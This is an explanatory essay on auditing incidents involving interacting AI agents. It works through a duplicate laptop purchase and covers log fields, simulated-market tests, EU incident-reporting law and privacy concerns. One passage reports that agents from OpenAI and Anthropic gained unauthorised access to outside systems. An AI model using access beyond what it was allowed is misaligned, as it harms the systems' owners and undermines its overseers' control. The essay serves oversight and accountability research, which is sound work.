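The user gets two laptops and a bill for $2,200. The buyer's agent repeats any request that goes unanswered for 30 seconds. The seller's agent treats every acceptance as an order, and the payment agent pays any request below the limit. Each agent would pass a test in which the other two responded promptly.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a log format with most of what an auditor would need here: the time, numbers identifying the whole task and the step that led to the logged one, both agents' identities, the permissions and the outcome. In *From Conversations to Commitments*, Eberhardt and Habiba (2026) add that an acceptance should point to the exact version of the offer. Each of these fields gives the auditor different information, which is lost if the three logs omit it.

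| Missing field | What the auditor can no longer tell |
|---|---|
| Task number (W7) | That the two payments belong to one purchase |
| Link from P2 back to P1 | Whether P2 was a repeat or a deliberate second order |
| Identity of each running copy | Whether one buying agent asked twice or two asked once each |
| Offer version (F3) | Whether both acceptances were for the same laptop and price |
| Synchronised time | Whether the buyer's agent repeated its request before or after the first payment |
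| Permission | Whether the $1,200 limit applied to each payment or to the whole task |
| Outcome | Whether both payments went through |

The task number is the key that links payments to orders. Without it, the auditor would have to match them by amount and time. If the seller sold 200 of these laptops an hour at the same price, it would receive more than three payments of $1,100 in an average minute.

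A small clock error can lead an auditor to blame the wrong party. If the payment company's clock ran ten seconds slow, its log would show P1 paid at 10:00:30, five seconds before the buyer's agent repeated its request. The auditor might then conclude that the agent ignored a completed payment. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists inconsistent clocks among the obstacles to incident reporting. Inconsistent clocks also slowed the investigation of the 2010 flash crash.

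Good fields can prevent the mistake as well as help explain it. If the buyer's agent had marked P2 as a repeat of P1, the payment agent could have recognised the duplicate and ignored it.

The auditor still has to obtain all three logs. Eberhardt and Habiba studied this problem using the example of an airline whose agent books stranded passengers into three competing hotels. Each hotel may see only its own negotiation, so only the airline can connect the three deals. They designed a shared, signed record using the AT Protocol, the technology behind the social network Bluesky. The design had mechanisms to support five of their six requirements, but it could not control who reads each record. Adding confidentiality reduced the shared record to separate two-party channels for everyone except the airline. An auditor would therefore need either the cooperation of the company at the centre or the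 legal power to demand every log. Eberhardt and Habiba did not measure whether their design works better than ordinary logs with equivalent controls.

If one agent buys an extra laptop, a refund fixes the mistake. But if a thousand buying agents follow the same 30-second retry rule, a one-minute slowdown at the payment company would make them all resend their requests, which would slow it further. An auditor could reconstruct one purchase perfectly and still miss this feedback loop.

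### Testing many agents together

A joint test places many agents in one artificial economy and gives it a shock, a sudden change from outside. Such a test could reveal the loop before it affected real customers. The tester would put a thousand buying agents in a simulated market with sellers and a payment agent, delay the payments by 35 seconds, and count the duplicate orders. In their Microsoft talk *Guiding the AI disruption to the Good Place*, Lara and Rothschild present simulated markets as a way to study monitoring and auditing, and to see how well a market withstands malicious agents.

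Microsoft's own simulated market has up to 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, gave each customer a request, such as certain Mexican dishes from a restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's agent could search, exchange messages with businesses, receive offers and pay. They scored each purchase as

benefit = value × fit − price

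where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The value was twice the average price of the items, so a customer who paid $20 for an unsuitable meal scored −20.

Some models came close to the best possible total benefit when the search tool showed them only the three best matches. With an ordinary keyword search, the total benefit fell when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw.

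The agents also tended to take the first offer they received, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and market. They rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although in their mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, it was 4.5-fold. If real agents behaved this way, a seller could gain more by answering faster than by offering a better price. The experiment did not test whether sellers would start answering faster, because its agents did not learn from one round to the next. It also did not include a shock, which the researchers leave to future work.

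### A town with more tourists

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) came closer to a full joint test. It simulated Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 100 agents and 762 businesses and other places. The agents worked shifts, bought food and chatted, and some owned businesses and could change prices. The simulation tracked every rupee, so the researchers could follow the money that tourists spent.

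They compared runs with different numbers of tourists, each lasting two simulated weeks.

| | 0.5 tourists an hour | 6 tourists an hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue, rupees | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.6 |
| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.5 |
| Revenue for each of those businesses | 953 | 2,922 | 3.1 |
| Wages paid, rupees | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |

Revenue more than quadrupled, but the difference in wages was small and could easily be due to chance, so wages fell from 90 per cent of revenue to 20 per cent. Owners changed about 0.3 per cent of menu prices whether the town was quiet or busy. In another experiment, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 agents chosen at random. Almost two weeks later, 96.7 per cent of the resulting gap in wealth remained.

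The paper's abstract calls the rise in tourism a shock, but these headline figures compare towns that were quiet throughout with towns that were busy throughout. Separate runs included a temporary surge of tourists lasting 60 simulated hours.

The design also explains part of the result. The menus started with fixed prices, and owners used the price-setting tool only about 18 times per run, out of about 28,000 actions by all the agents. Regmi and colleagues did not test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would have changed the outcome. Many real cafés would also keep the same menus and hourly pay for two weeks, though they would probably give staff more hours.

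The choice of model had a large effect. When the researchers replaced Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the median agent's wealth fell by 23 per cent, and every other outcome they compared changed too. For each outcome, all nine matched pairs of runs differed in the same direction, which would happen by chance with probability

2 × (1/2)⁹ ≈ 0.004

Removing the agents' memory made no detectable difference to the economy, but with only six matched pairs the test could have missed one.

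The length of the run also mattered. After two weeks, the ranking of agents by wealth had a correlation of 0.96 with the initial ranking. In the only run that lasted 26 weeks, the correlation fell to 0.75. A tester who stopped after two weeks would have thought the ranking was almost fixed.

Joint tests are more useful for finding ways a market can fail and for comparing two rules under the same conditions than for forecasting. Neither simulation can predict how much wages or prices would change in a real town, because both used invented customers or residents, and the simulated town gave every agent the same model. A real economy mixes models, people and older software. To compare two rules, a payment company could run the laptop market with and without numbered repeats. It would have to rerun the test whenever a major supplier changed its model, and it would need real logs to know which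 models to include and how long payments take.

### What the law requires

The European Union imposes the most relevant duties, but several have not taken effect. Since 2 August 2026, Article 73 of its AI Act has required providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The substantive requirements for those systems take effect in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

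The Act will also require high-risk systems to record events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify log fields for tool calls or for work that one agent hands to another. A company could therefore comply and still keep logs that an auditor can't link to anyone else's.

According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a deployer must notify the provider of a serious incident before notifying the authorities, though the paper favors notifying both at once. The provider must then investigate, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that providers have no specific duty to report their findings. The findings may therefore stay with the provider, which has the most reason to blame someone else's agent.

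These duties suit incidents with one obvious source. In 2026, for example, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and each developer could investigate its own agent. The laptop purchase would probably fall outside the rules, because an ordinary shopping agent is not a high-risk system and one duplicate order is not a serious incident. If a million agents made the same mistake in an hour, the total could be serious, but each company would still see many small errors and an agent that had followed its rules.

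*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that existing AI rules assess incidents one at a time. California's law on frontier models refers to "a single incident". The EU's AI Act mentions harm that spreads along the supply chain but doesn't say how to detect a pattern. By contrast, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires a financial firm to combine related computer incidents that have the same root cause. That would help if one bank's payment agent caused many small failures, but if the cause lay in how three companies' agents responded to one another, it would help only if someone compared the companies' reports.

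More reports won't help auditors compare incidents if the reports go to different places. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes how one leak of patient data by an agent could require separate reports under cybersecurity, privacy and financial rules, each with its own deadline. The EU has considered a single entry point for reports, which would make incidents easier to compare if the reports shared a task number or named the other agents involved.

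Many countries do not require anyone to report serious AI incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) recorded 105 findings on serious-incident reporting. It confirmed that there was no rule in 78 of them and found a provision that requires or recommends reporting in the other 27.

### Privacy and control

If an agent pays someone's rent, books their doctor's appointments and answers their email, its log can hold a fuller record of that person's life than any one of those services would. Chan and colleagues accept that governments and deployers could abuse such records. They propose collecting less data where the risk is low and giving each investigator only the access needed. Some investigators would see only totals, and others would see records without names. To see named records, an investigator would have to show a compelling need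 and might also need an independent party's approval. The researchers also suggest data trusts, in which users' representatives decide who may see the data.

This reply works well for investigating a known event. To explain the double payment, an auditor needs only the entries for task W7 from three companies. The reply works less well for finding unreported problems, because that means searching many people's records. Supervisors could answer some questions with private totals of the kind proposed for investment advisers, but totals don't show which agent influenced which.

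Six months of logs may be too little to investigate an attacker who gradually corrupts an agent's memory, but keeping everything for years would give thieves and officials more to misuse. A company could keep task numbers, times and outcomes for longer than the text of conversations, since those fields are enough to link the logs. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) counts users' prompts among the sensitive material that investigators may need, so deleting them early would sometimes hide why an agent acted.

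The other objection is that these measures could give a few companies too much power. If banks accepted only agents from approved deployers, people would have to use those deployers no matter how much data the deployers logged. A handful of companies also dominate cloud computing, so if they monitored their customers, they would be monitoring much of society. China's proposed central register would raise a similar concern about the power of the state.

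Chan and colleagues answer that standards could begin as voluntary and a non-profit could certify identifiers for free. Their model is Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues the certificates websites use for secure connections. Identifiers could also be compulsory only for dangerous tools or large businesses. Courts could be more lenient with users who comply, instead of tool providers refusing everyone else. The researchers concede that voluntary standards might not reveal malicious use.

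The comparison with Let's Encrypt holds for a certificate that shows only who controls an agent's key, which a computer can check cheaply. Certifying that an agent is safe would require testing and judgement, and would give the issuer the gatekeeping power that critics fear. An auditor needs only the first kind of certificate to link three logs. Regulators could therefore start by requiring free identifiers and shared task numbers for business agents that place orders or make payments, and exempt agents that run on people's own computers.
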